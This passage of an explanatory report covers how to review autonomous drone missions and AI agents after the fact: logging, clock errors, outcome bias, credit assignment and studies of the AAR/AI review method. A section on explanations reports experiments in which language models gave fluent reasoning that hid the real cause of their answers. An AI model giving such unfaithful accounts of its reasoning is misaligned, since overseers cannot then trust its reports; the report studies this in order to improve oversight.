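If each supervisor checks less, this can cancel out the benefit of adding people. Suppose one supervisor working alone checks 90% of a machine's doubtful decisions and so misses one in ten. If three supervisors each check only half, independently of each other, one decision in eight will go unchecked, which is slightly worse.

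The AWACS crew disagreed about who had to identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance team said it was responsible only for the area south of the no-fly zone. The other controllers said surveillance had to track unknown aircraft everywhere. According to Leveson and colleagues, Air Force regulations made surveillance responsible for unknown aircraft throughout the zone. The crew's accounts are weak evidence of what people believed at the time, because the crew faced possible courts-martial and had a reason to say the duty was someone else's.

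The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that after the inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of "a shocking number" of individual failures. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director, who was acquitted. But unclear duties can produce many individual failures at once. A commander can reduce the risk by giving each task to a named person and requiring the recipient to confirm every handover. An unanswered alert should also go to someone else instead of disappearing after a minute.

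## What must a review establish to judge an agent's mission effectiveness?

After a mission, the commander has to find out whether it achieved its purpose and what the agents, the supervisors or the planners should do differently next time. The US Army's usual method is the after-action review, which relies on the people who took part to describe what they saw and what they were trying to do. Because a drone can't do this, a review of its mission depends much more on what its software recorded.

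### The Army's after-action review

Until the early 1970s, umpires decided the outcome of training battles. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) reports that the umpires judged an assault by such things as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. The senior umpire then lectured the unit on its errors, and soldiers often resented the lecture.

Army researchers looked for better evidence of who had hit whom in exercises. In a system introduced in 1973, soldiers wore numbers on their helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To "shoot" an opponent, a soldier read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. Lasers later replaced the telescopes. The researchers developed the after-action review for these exercises in the mid-1970s, modeling it partly on the group interviews that the historian S.L.A.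 Marshall held with soldiers right after Second World War battles.

The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides a review's discussion into four parts. The unit first reviews what was supposed to happen, using the commander's intent and the orders. It then establishes what happened from as many viewpoints as possible, including that of the soldiers who played the enemy. Next, it decides what went well or badly, and finally what to change and who will make the changes. A facilitator asks open questions and leaves the conclusions to the unit. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's takes about two hours.

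Before the discussion, the commander chooses which tasks to examine and who will observe them. Observers note the time, place and people involved in each event so that the facilitator can merge their notes. After the discussion, the unit retrains or changes its procedures. The Army's newer manual also covers reviews in combat, according to *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (U.S. Army, 2025).

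Morrison and Meliza give a fictional example in which the enemy destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground, because another platoon gave no covering fire. In the discussion afterwards, the unit learns that the second platoon had reached its position late. If the unit had stopped at the lack of covering fire, it might have practised shooting instead of getting into position on time.

For decades there was little evidence that after-action reviews worked. Early studies tested whole training programmes without separating out the review, and *Establishing an Intellectual and Theoretical Foundation for the After Action Review Process* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2011) still called the investigations "few and anecdotal". *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) combined 61 military and civilian studies and found an average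 improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who has had a review does better than about 79% of people who haven't. This is good evidence that reviews help people learn, but it doesn't show how often a review identifies the right cause.

The discussion in a review can also fall short of what the manual prescribes. In *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review Process* (2010), Bliss, Minnis and colleagues observed six reviews at the Army's National Training Center. They judged the reviews generally effective and found plenty of recorded data, but little evaluation of it. The soldiers were often passive, deferential to rank and reluctant to criticise.

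### What a drone cannot tell the review

The review relies on participants to report what they saw and intended. The leader of the late platoon can explain that a blocked bridge forced a detour, and the others can ask why nobody reported it. Bliss and colleagues warn that participants can have false memories, and recommend that team members check each other's accounts and watch recordings. But participants can at least answer questions that nobody thought of before the mission.

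If a drone arrives late, reviewers have only the data its software stored. If the software saved the route but not the reason for choosing it, reviewers can't recover that reason by asking questions afterwards. A language model could write a plausible explanation from the log, but it would be a guess. Researchers have adapted the review to AI agents by giving human judges structured questions, though the answers still depend on what the judges can see of the agent's decisions.

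### Task performance and mission effectiveness

Suppose a commander wants to find a convoy hidden in a town before it leaves. A planner gives a drone 40 buildings to photograph in an hour, and it takes clear photographs of all 40 on time. Meanwhile, the convoy drives unseen out of a timber yard that wasn't on the list. The drone has perfect task performance but zero mission effectiveness. US joint doctrine expresses the difference as two questions: "Are we doing things right?" and "Are we doing the right things?"

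Another drone photographs 30 buildings, detects dust on a road, leaves its route and finds the convoy. It scores 75% on the assigned task but achieves the purpose of the mission. Developers who chose between the two drones by task score would pick the one that missed the convoy.

Comparing the two measures helps the review decide where to look for a cause.

| | Convoy found | Convoy missed |
|---|---|---|
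| **All tasks done** | Check whether the plan worked or the drone was lucky | Check the plan first, then whether the drone ignored signs of the convoy |
| **Some tasks not done** | Check whether the drone had a good reason, and permission, to leave its tasks | Check whether the missing tasks would have revealed the convoy |

In the first drone's case, the fault probably lies with the planner, who left the timber yard off the list. The drone is also at fault if one of its photographs showed the convoy and its orders allowed it to follow.

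The commander also has to define success before launch. Otherwise, someone may call a failed mission a success by claiming afterward that its purpose was to map the town. The definition should cover the possibility that the convoy isn't there. If it left the day before, a thorough search that finds nothing is a success, because the commander then knows to look elsewhere.

### Missing data, wrong clocks and uncertain damage

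When the link to a drone fails, the supervisor's log has a gap, which the drone's own memory can fill if it returns. The record is usually lost if the drone is shot down, so the missing logs come disproportionately from the flights that went worst. Ten clean logs from a group of twelve drones therefore don't show that the group navigated well, because navigation errors may have led the other two over an air-defence battery. Each drone can partly reduce this loss of data by sending its neighbours a short summary every few seconds. The log should also distinguish periods when the camera detected nothing from periods with no data. Otherwise, a reviewer could mistake a six-minute gap in which a convoy escaped for six quiet minutes.

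When two systems' clocks disagree, their logs can show events in the wrong order. Suppose a supervisor orders a drone to abort at 14:02:10 by the ground station's clock, and the drone's log records a weapon release at 14:02:08. If the drone's clock was four seconds behind the ground station's, the drone fired at 14:02:12, two seconds after the order, even though the logs show it firing first.

An exchange of messages can reveal the error. Suppose the ground station sends a message at 10:00:00, the drone replies immediately with a message its clock stamps 09:59:57, and the reply arrives at 10:00:02. If the message took one second in each direction, the drone's clock should have read 10:00:01, so it was four seconds slow. The drone should also log when each order arrives, so that the review can compare the arrival and the release on the same clock and see whether the drone could have obeyed.

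Laser equipment can settle whether a shot hit in training, but in war the evidence may be a picture of smoke, and an attack drone that explodes on impact can't photograph the result. If 60 of 100 attacked vehicles are really out of action, and analysts recognise 90% of these but also wrongly report 20% of the other 40 as destroyed, they will report 54 + 8 = 62 vehicles destroyed. The total is almost right, but the analysts have misjudged 14 vehicles: eight that can still fight, and six that commanders may waste a second attack on. A review that relies on the total could rate the drones accurately but miss these errors, and commanders could then send troops towards a working tank.

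The software may also have changed since the mission. If developers have retrained the drone's image recognition, a test of the new version can't show why the old one missed the convoy. Reviewers need the exact software version, settings and maps the drone used. They also need the version of the display the supervisor used, since an alert added after the mission might have led the supervisor to act differently.

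### Good decisions with bad luck

Suppose two identical drones each have to pass a missile battery, and their maps give a 5% chance of loss on the valley route and 30% on the ridge. One takes the valley and is lost, while the other takes the ridge and gets home. A reviewer who sees only the results may praise the choice of the ridge, even though the valley was the better choice given the maps.

Knowing how a mission turned out can distort a reviewer's judgment of the decisions behind it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, even when they had the same information about how it was made. As a simple precaution, reviewers can rate a drone's decision before they learn the result, using the information the drone had when it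 decided.

They also have to check whether that information was reliable. The 5% risk estimate for the valley might have come from a month-old map. One loss is little evidence that the estimate was wrong, because a 5% risk produces a loss sooner or later. Twenty losses in 100 similar flights would show that it was too low.

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they reward a program for its decisions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a small test in which a program's first choice leads either to a branch where its last choice determines whether it wins or to one where a coin toss does. The last choice should get no credit for a win by coin toss, yet most of the established methods compared in the paper gave it some. The paper also quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov's advice to "question success as vigorously as you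 question failure". For a commander, this means reviewing successful missions too, since the drone on the ridge may not get home next time.

### Agent, supervisor, teammates or enemy

A drone classifies a bus as an army truck and proposes to attack it. The supervisor has 30 seconds to object but is busy with another drone, and the attack goes ahead. The causes could include the drone's software, the supervisor, the planner who gave one person too many drones, a teammate that passed on a bad picture, or an enemy who painted military trucks to look like buses.

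*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) proposes assigning a failure in a team of software agents to the point at which it became inevitable. If one agent makes an error that another was supposed to catch, the failure belongs to the agent that missed it. By analogy, the attack on the bus would be the supervisor's failure. The rule is clear, but it can hide a bad design if the supervisor had no realistic chance to check. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had about a minute and almost no independent information. A fair review therefore has to establish what the supervisor could see, how many other requests were waiting and how long a proper check would have taken.

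Supervisors can also make an agent look better than it is. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) discusses a medical case in which a clinician can override an AI's treatment suggestions, so part of the AI's effect on the patient depends on how the clinician responds. Suppose two drones each propose 100 attacks. The first makes 20 bad proposals, and the supervisor stops 18. The second makes five, and the supervisor stops two. The first drone causes two bad attacks and the second causes three, so the first looks safer although it makes four times as many errors. With a busier supervisor, the first could easily become the more dangerous one. Reviewers can detect this only if the log includes rejected proposals.

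Finding the decisive error is hard even with good logs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures by software agents that answered research questions or repaired code. The best method that used only the complete logs identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases but the decisive step in only 30.3%. When the logs contained only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or configuration, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the figures were 53.5% and 14.2%.

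Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may do better. Drones also fail in different ways. But recording inputs probably helps with drones too, because nobody can judge a turn to the left without knowing what the drone had just seen or heard. Some disagreement will remain because, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, experts with different ideas of the right strategy can reasonably blame different steps.

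### Sharing credit between scouts

Credit for a success can also be hard to assign to individual agents. For example, scouts A and B might both find site 1 while scout C finds site 2. One way to measure each scout's contribution is to count how many fewer sites the team would have found without it. A and B each score 0, because the other would still have found site 1, and C scores 1. The scores add up to 1 although the team found two sites, and a commander who took them literally might leave out both A and B and miss site 1.

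The Shapley value solves this by averaging each scout's credit over every order in which the scouts could have joined the team. In each order, a scout gets credit for the sites it adds when it joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
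| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

The values add up to two, the number of sites found. *SAVOIR* (2026) explains that the method also gives equal credit for equal contributions and no credit to a member that never adds anything.

Averaging each aircraft's added value over every order in which the team could be assembled can reveal a contribution that a count of discoveries would miss. If a fourth aircraft, D, finds no sites but relays the scouts' reports across a ridge, and a site counts only if its report arrives, then Site 1 needs D and either A or B. D gets two-thirds of the credit for that site, and A and B get one-sixth each. Site 2 needs both C and D, which get half each. D's total is about 1.17, more than any scout's.

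The Shapley value divides credit for a result, but it doesn't show whom the commander should send next time. A and B each score 0.5, yet the result of this mission would have been the same if only one had gone. Sending both was still useful if each had an independent 80% chance of spotting site 1, because it raised the chance that at least one would spot it to 96%.

Calculating the values also requires knowing what every smaller team would have achieved. Twelve drones can form 4,096 possible teams, counting the empty one. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that rerunning a task without one agent is resource-intensive and can change what all the others do. Their method instead uses a single record to trace which agents supplied the information behind each part of the final answer. In a test with three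 medical question-answering agents, it needed 85.7% fewer calls to the AI model than testing every team, and it produced similar rankings. The method suits agents that work by exchanging text. If scout A's engine noise drove a vehicle into scout B's view, their messages would not show A's contribution.

### What replay adds

The simplest kind of replay is a recording. By the late 1980s, Army trainers could rewatch a simulated tank battle from any angle and at different speeds. Watching a replay helps people agree on what happened, but it can be slow. Morrison and Meliza note that someone might watch a 15-minute engagement to learn that only two of four tanks had fired, which a table would show immediately.

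A simulator can also rerun the mission with one decision changed, for example to test whether the drone would have found the convoy if the supervisor had sent it along the east road. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) did this with a simulated hospital patient whose treatment had failed. They estimated that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's advice at one step. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. A military review could use the same approach to separate the direct effect of a supervisor's override from the effect of the decisions that followed it.

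The answer depends on the simulator's model of the world. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several models can fit the same record but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. In the convoy example, the log is consistent with the trucks leaving because the drivers heard the drone or because they had orders to leave at that time. In the first case, the convoy would have stayed if the drone had flown higher, but in the second it would have left anyway.

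Li and colleagues' method reuses the recorded events until the new run departs from the old one, then draws new random events. It assumes that chance events in different situations are independent, which could mislead a military review. If a hidden radar helped the enemy shoot down a drone on the north route, it might also have covered the south route. A simulation that treated the loss as bad luck on the north route would make the south route look safe.

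Reviewers should check that the simulator can reproduce the original mission before they trust a changed run. They can then try several plausible models of the enemy. If the convoy escapes under all of them, the finding is much stronger than if it escapes under one. Replay may still add only a little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rerunning the software agents raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%.

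### How little ten successes prove

Even a perfect review of one mission can't establish how reliable an agent is. Suppose an agent has completed ten comparable, independent missions and succeeded in all of them. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this record is *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.74 and smaller when *p* is lower. At 95% confidence, ten successes therefore support only the claim that the success rate is above about 74%.

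| Successes without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 29 | Above 90% |
| 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 | Above 99% |

Most military records are weaker than this, because the missions are neither independent nor comparable. Ten flights over the same road on one clear afternoon show little about how a drone performs in fog. Twelve drones running the same software on one mission share the same faults and weather, so they provide much less evidence than twelve separate missions. The success rate may also fall because the enemy learns, for example by moving convoys at night, even if the drones work as well as before.

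A software update can make most of the record irrelevant. If developers replaced the recognition software after the sixth mission, only four successes belong to the current version, and they support only the claim that its success rate is above 47%. Some of the recorded successes may also be wrong. In the earlier example of damage reports, 54 of the 62 vehicles reported destroyed (87%) had actually been destroyed. If each mission's success was judged from one such report, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten successes were real is only about one in four.

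Comparisons between agents are just as uncertain. Suppose one agent succeeds in all ten of its missions and another succeeds in eight of ten. Even if the agents were equally good, two failures in 20 missions would both belong to the same agent 47% of the time.

Reviewers can get more evidence from each mission by counting individual decisions. Ten missions may contain 400 vehicle identifications, enough to estimate an error rate fairly well if the missions cover varied conditions. But the error rate measures only task performance. A drone can correctly identify every vehicle it sees and still miss a convoy that leaves by another road.

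### What to record, and current tools

To deal with these problems, the people who plan the mission have to decide in advance what to store.

| What the review needs to find out | What to record |
|---|---|
| What counted as success | The purpose, tasks, limits and standards set before launch, and every later change |
| What the agent knew | Sensor data, detections with their confidence, maps, and messages with their time of arrival |
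| Why it acted | The options it considered, their scores, the rule it applied, and proposals the supervisor rejected |
| What the supervisor could do | The contents of the screen, alerts, waiting requests, and each approval or veto with its time |
| What teammates contributed | Every vehicle's position, tasks and messages, including messages that failed to arrive |
| The order of events | Each clock's error, and the start and end of every gap |
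| Which system flew | Versions and settings of the software on the vehicles and at the ground station |
| What happened to the target and the enemy | Later pictures and reports, with their source and degree of certainty |

Storing all this is easier than sending it. Twelve drones that each record video at 8 megabits per second produce about 29 gigabytes in a 40-minute mission, which fits on a small memory card. Sending it over a shared link of 1 megabit per second would take 64 hours. The drones therefore have to keep the full record on board and send only the most important parts during the mission, such as decisions, detections and faults.

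Software has supported after-action reviews for decades. In the 1990s, the Army developed a system that could prepare maps, tables and timelines within ten minutes of the end of a simulated battle. An earlier system couldn't synchronise radio conversations with the events on screen, which was a serious weakness because the conversations explained much of what happened. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, by Keiser, examined 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies and found that technology was common but usually had only a supporting role.

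*Reducing Manual Reconstruction in AAR*, Mamula's proposal for the 2026 MODSIM conference on modelling and simulation, describes software meant to reduce the time people spend piecing events together by hand. The software uses existing exercise data to produce a timeline, findings about movement and timing, and a comparison of the planned and actual routes. It also indicates how far reviewers can rely on the data. It gives no pass or fail score, leaving the judgement to evaluators. Mamula proposes to test it on one type of mission, measuring how long reviews take to prepare and how consistently evaluators interpret them, but reports no results.

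The software is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same findings. The findings are therefore easier to check, but they can still be wrong. An undetected clock error, for example, would produce the same wrong timeline every time. Comparing the actual route with the planned one mainly measures task performance. The drone that photographed all 40 buildings would match its plan perfectly, but the evaluators would need evidence from outside its log to learn that the convoy had gone.

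## Do structured reviews and explanations help people judge an agent?

Even with a complete log, a reviewer has to choose which decisions to examine and judge whether each was sound. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a method from Oregon State University, gives the reviewer questions to answer in a fixed order. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with one small study, and *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added another.

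In the Army's review, a unit discusses its own performance to improve it, whereas in AAR/AI one person assesses a machine and decides when to rely on it. A facilitator still asks the questions, but no other participant can correct a reviewer who misremembers or misunderstands an event. The discussion doesn't change how the machine behaves, so someone has to pass the findings on to its developers.

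### The seven steps

The table applies the method to a drone searching a town for a convoy. The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 as an inner loop throughout the mission.

| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what was the situation? | The reviewer learns how to use the replay and reads the map |
| 2. Explain the objective | What was the agent trying to do? | Find the convoy before it leaves |
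| 3. Predict | What should happen next? | "It should search the timber yard" |
| 4. Observe | What happened? | It photographed the market again |
| 5. Explain | Why did it happen? | "The first picture may have been blurred" |
| 6. Judge | Would I let it make this decision for me, and what would I change? | "Not until its map includes the timber yard" |
| 7. Sum up | What went well or badly overall? | It chose routes well but search areas badly |

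The reviewer makes a prediction before seeing the agent's choice, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the choice was obvious. In step 5, the reviewer gives their own reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card, and then sees the agent's explanation. If the explanation came first, the reviewer might repeat it.

### Two studies with a strategy game

The researchers tested the method on a game they built in StarCraft II. Two AI players each defend two bases, one in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. In every round, each player spends its income on buildings that produce soldiers, with the other's purchases hidden. The soldiers then march and fight by themselves. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the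 weakest base loses.

The agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. It had three neural networks: one picked out promising purchases, one predicted the state of the game after both sides had bought, and one estimated the chance of winning from that state. The agent looked two rounds ahead and chose the purchase with the best worst case. For one round, the rule is

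*V* = max*ₐ* min*ᵦ* *v*(*T*(*s*, *a*, *b*))

where *s* is the current state, *a* the agent's purchase, *b* the enemy's purchase, *T* the predicted next state and *v* the estimated chance of winning from it. Suppose marines would give the agent a 70% chance if the enemy buys immortals but 40% if it buys banelings, while banelings would give it 50% and 55%. The agent buys banelings, because their worst case is 50% instead of 40%.

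The explanation was a diagram of this search, with the current state at the top and possible purchases, enemy replies and predicted states branching below it.

In the first study, 11 students who knew strategy games but had never taken an AI class used paper diagrams to review a 22-round game. To fit each session into two hours, they examined eight decisions, every third one plus the last. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, but some found them repetitive.

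Several students also inferred more from the diagram than it showed. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, although it searched only two rounds ahead. The network that estimated its chance of winning may have given higher estimates to attacks on that lane, which would make its moves look like a long-term plan. A commander who makes the same mistake may expect a drone to keep following a plan when it has none.

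In the second study, 22 people used an interactive version to review the same seven decisions by the same agent. One group saw the full diagram. The other saw only the agent's possible purchases and their scores, without the predicted enemy replies and future states.

People who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. They also reported nine flaws or confusing points, while the other group reported four. All four of those reports questioned the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent all its money. People who saw the predictions could also check them against the game, and one wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong."

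The diagram showed the enemy reply that the agent considered most effective, which gave a reviewer something definite to check. But a failed prediction doesn't always mean the agent has a fault. In the earlier example, the diagram would show the enemy answering marines with banelings. If the enemy bought immortals instead, the agent might still have been right about which reply was more dangerous. A prediction that breaks the rules of the game is much clearer evidence of a fault.

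Dodge and colleagues measured how often people used the explanation, not whether their judgements were correct. People who saw more also had more to comment on.

The large diagrams were a burden for some participants. Half of the 20 people whose interactions the researchers describe only moved or zoomed the diagram and never opened the extra branches. Some participants wanted more options, and one asked for all possible actions and outcomes, which would have been far too many to read. Among the 15 people who completed a questionnaire, the group with predictions reported more frustration (a median of 9, compared with 3) but less mental demand (11, compared with 14.5). With so few people, these differences are only suggestive.

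### Does the structure help people find faults?

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled comparison with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. They assigned 33 people to use AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. Both groups had the same tutorial, predicted the agent's moves and saw the same diagrams, which contained ten known faults.

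The comparison group described what the agent had done and then searched the diagram in any order. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why the agent had acted that way and suggest changes. They could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The experiment tested these additions together, so it can't show whether the questions, the labels or the row-by-row search caused the difference between the groups.

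| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The paper also reports that people with AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find each fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, and the share of faults they found was about three times as high. People with AAR/AI also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain part of their advantage.

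Even with AAR/AI, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. If each reviewer had an independent 23% chance of finding a given fault, it would take nine reviewers to have a 90% chance of finding it. They would also produce about 120 reports, most of them false alarms by the study's standard. That standard may be too strict, because it counted only the ten chosen faults, and some of the other reports may have described real weaknesses.

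The faults included impossible predictions, such as a damaged base regaining health, or one building producing two immortals in a round when it could make only one. The researchers had exaggerated some faults because people in early trials rarely noticed them. The researchers originally found impossible predictions with scripts that searched for broken rules. Software could do the same for a drone, for example by flagging a prediction that its fuel will rise in flight. Human reviewers would then have more time for faults that are hard to write a rule for, such as a poor choice of where to search.

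Participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. A commander reviewing a successful mission has less reason to be suspicious.

### Debriefing people who work with robots

When a person supervises several vehicles, a review also has to help that person improve. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviews do this in an Army-funded experiment. Sixty-six people each supervised two simulated ground vehicles that sometimes stopped to ask for help or marked the wrong objects. Each person supervised one mission, had a review, and then supervised a second mission.

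One group watched a replay that used colours to show when each vehicle was driving itself, slowing down or stopped, and that included a record of their own control inputs. Another group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only heard a description of what they had done. The average score rose from 8.7 to 10.4, but the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group had some form of review, so practice alone could have produced the whole gain.

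Situation awareness improved by an average of 19% with the coloured replay and 20% with the spoken description, although the paper's abstract says that the replay improved it more than the other reviews did. The replay looked better among the 28 people who began with below-average awareness, who gained 72% with it, compared with 42% with the description and 22% with the recording. These differences weren't statistically significant either, so the result justifies running a larger trial but not buying the software.

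A reviewer may also want to ask questions that the designers of a replay didn't anticipate. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a person and an AI agent building a house together in the game Minecraft. The tool combines video from both players' viewpoints with a chat window, where the language model GPT-4 answers the reviewer's questions using the agent's logs and notes on how the agent works.

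One of their agents follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch it used for each action, so the language model only has to put the recorded rule into words. Without that record, its explanation would be a guess. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study of a robot whose log-based explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. This is risky because a reviewer may assume that a clear explanation is correct.

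### Explanations and the decision to rely on an agent

Knowing when to overrule an agent is a different skill from finding a fault in a diagram. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this skill with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical data.

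| Information added | Accepted correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | 40.0% without, 37.7% with (no significant change) |
| Separate assessments | Rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | Fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |

Explanations made people accept more good advice but didn't help them catch bad advice. The separate assessments made people accept more good and bad advice alike. This effect came from cases where the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. A drone display that shows a camera and a radar in agreement could mislead a supervisor in the same way if one decoy has fooled both sensors.

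The best of the four groups judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, so all four groups would have done better on average by always following the AI. That wouldn't be a safe policy for weapons, where one wrong attack can matter more than many correct ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another set of experiments, on visual reasoning tasks, in which the main gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer itself. The additional kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other.

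Explanations may be more useful when people later learn the right answer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback on the right answer, working with AI was worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, it was better by about 0.3, although the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the studies included feedback, and none directly compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

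If feedback is the cause, explanations are more useful in a review than in the middle of a mission, because a reviewer can often check them against the result, while a supervisor with 30 seconds to veto an attack can't. This advantage shrinks when the result remains uncertain, as it often does after an attack.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Suppose a drone turns back before a ridge, and software explains that it was avoiding a radar. The explanation is plausible because the radar was there and turning back was sensible, but the drone may have turned back because its fuel was low. A commander who believes the explanation might send it over the ridge on the next mission, after the radar has gone, and lose it when the fuel runs out.

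In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in the reasoning steps that language models write before an answer. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. The conclusion has to depend on the stated reasons, and the explanation can't leave out an important cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that a faithful explanation can describe a model's bad reasoning.

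In one experiment, researchers arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models often picked that position for the next question and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem, but a fluent explanation of a decision still isn't enough to establish its cause.

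The diagrams in AAR/AI have an advantage here because they show part of the calculation that selected the action. But they are incomplete: in the fault-finding experiment, people saw five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched. They also couldn't show how the neural network produced its scores, and one participant asked, "Where does the % come from?"

A faithful diagram can also contain wrong predictions. If the agent chose marines because it expected immortals, a diagram that gives this reason is faithful even if banelings arrive. Comparing predictions with events therefore tests how accurately the agent models the world. To test whether an explanation gives the real cause, the reviewer has to change the stated cause and see whether the agent acts differently.

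*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of language models' behavior by changing the input. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of numbers for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers changed only those names to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

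They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour. Rerunning an agent with one thing changed may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than inspecting its internal activity.

For the drone, the reviewer could run the same software in a simulator 30 times under each of four conditions. The results might look like this:

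| | Low fuel | Plenty of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar present** | Turns back 29 times | Turns back 3 times |
| **No radar** | Turns back 28 times | Turns back 2 times |

Here fuel explains the turn, and the radar hardly matters. The reviewer needs all four conditions because a drone that turned back whenever either danger was present would still turn back if the radar were removed while fuel was low. The reviewer might then wrongly conclude that the drone ignored radars.

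The reviewer can then test the explanation by writing down a prediction before each later flight. This is useful when the two explanations predict different behavior, such as on a flight with plenty of fuel and a radar on the route. If the drone turns back on nearly every flight, correctly predicting that it will do so again is almost no evidence for the explanation.

### From a game to a mission

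AAR/AI takes a lot of time even for one agent. The inner loop took up to seven minutes per decision in the first study, and the fault-finding experiment allowed 10 to 40 minutes. If twelve drones each made an important decision every two minutes during a 40-minute mission, reviewing all 240 decisions at six minutes each would take 24 hours.

A reviewer with three hours could examine 30 of the 240 decisions. If 12 of the 240 were faulty, and the reviewer noticed 23% of the faults they looked at, a random sample would reveal no faults about 70% of the time. Software should therefore first pick out failed predictions, broken rules and decisions that the supervisor overruled. The reviewer would still need to check a few randomly chosen decisions to find errors the software misses. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting reviewers decide where to pause, which would save time but could lead them to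 focus on dramatic moments and miss less obvious mistakes.

When several drones work together, the explanation for one drone's action may be in another drone's log, as when a drone leaves its search area to cover for a neighbour. But a diagram of the whole team's choices would be impossible to read, because if each drone has 20 options, two drones have 400 combinations and twelve have about four quadrillion. The reviewer would need to start with the team's division of tasks and open individual drones' diagrams only where something looked wrong.

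The game's replay showed both sides' soldiers and money, so people could check almost any prediction about the next round. On a mission, a drone might predict that a convoy will stay under a bridge, and then no camera looks there again. The reviewer should record that prediction as unchecked, because counting such predictions as correct would make the drone's record look best where it gathered the least evidence.

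An enemy in war can also do things the agent's model doesn't include. The game's enemy had three types of soldier and two lanes, but a real enemy can use decoys or attack the radio link. As with the drone lost in the valley, a single surprise doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly. But if its predictions fail much more often than its stated confidence implies, the agent may be overconfident, or the enemy may have learned to mislead it.

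## What do military rules require of the supervisor?

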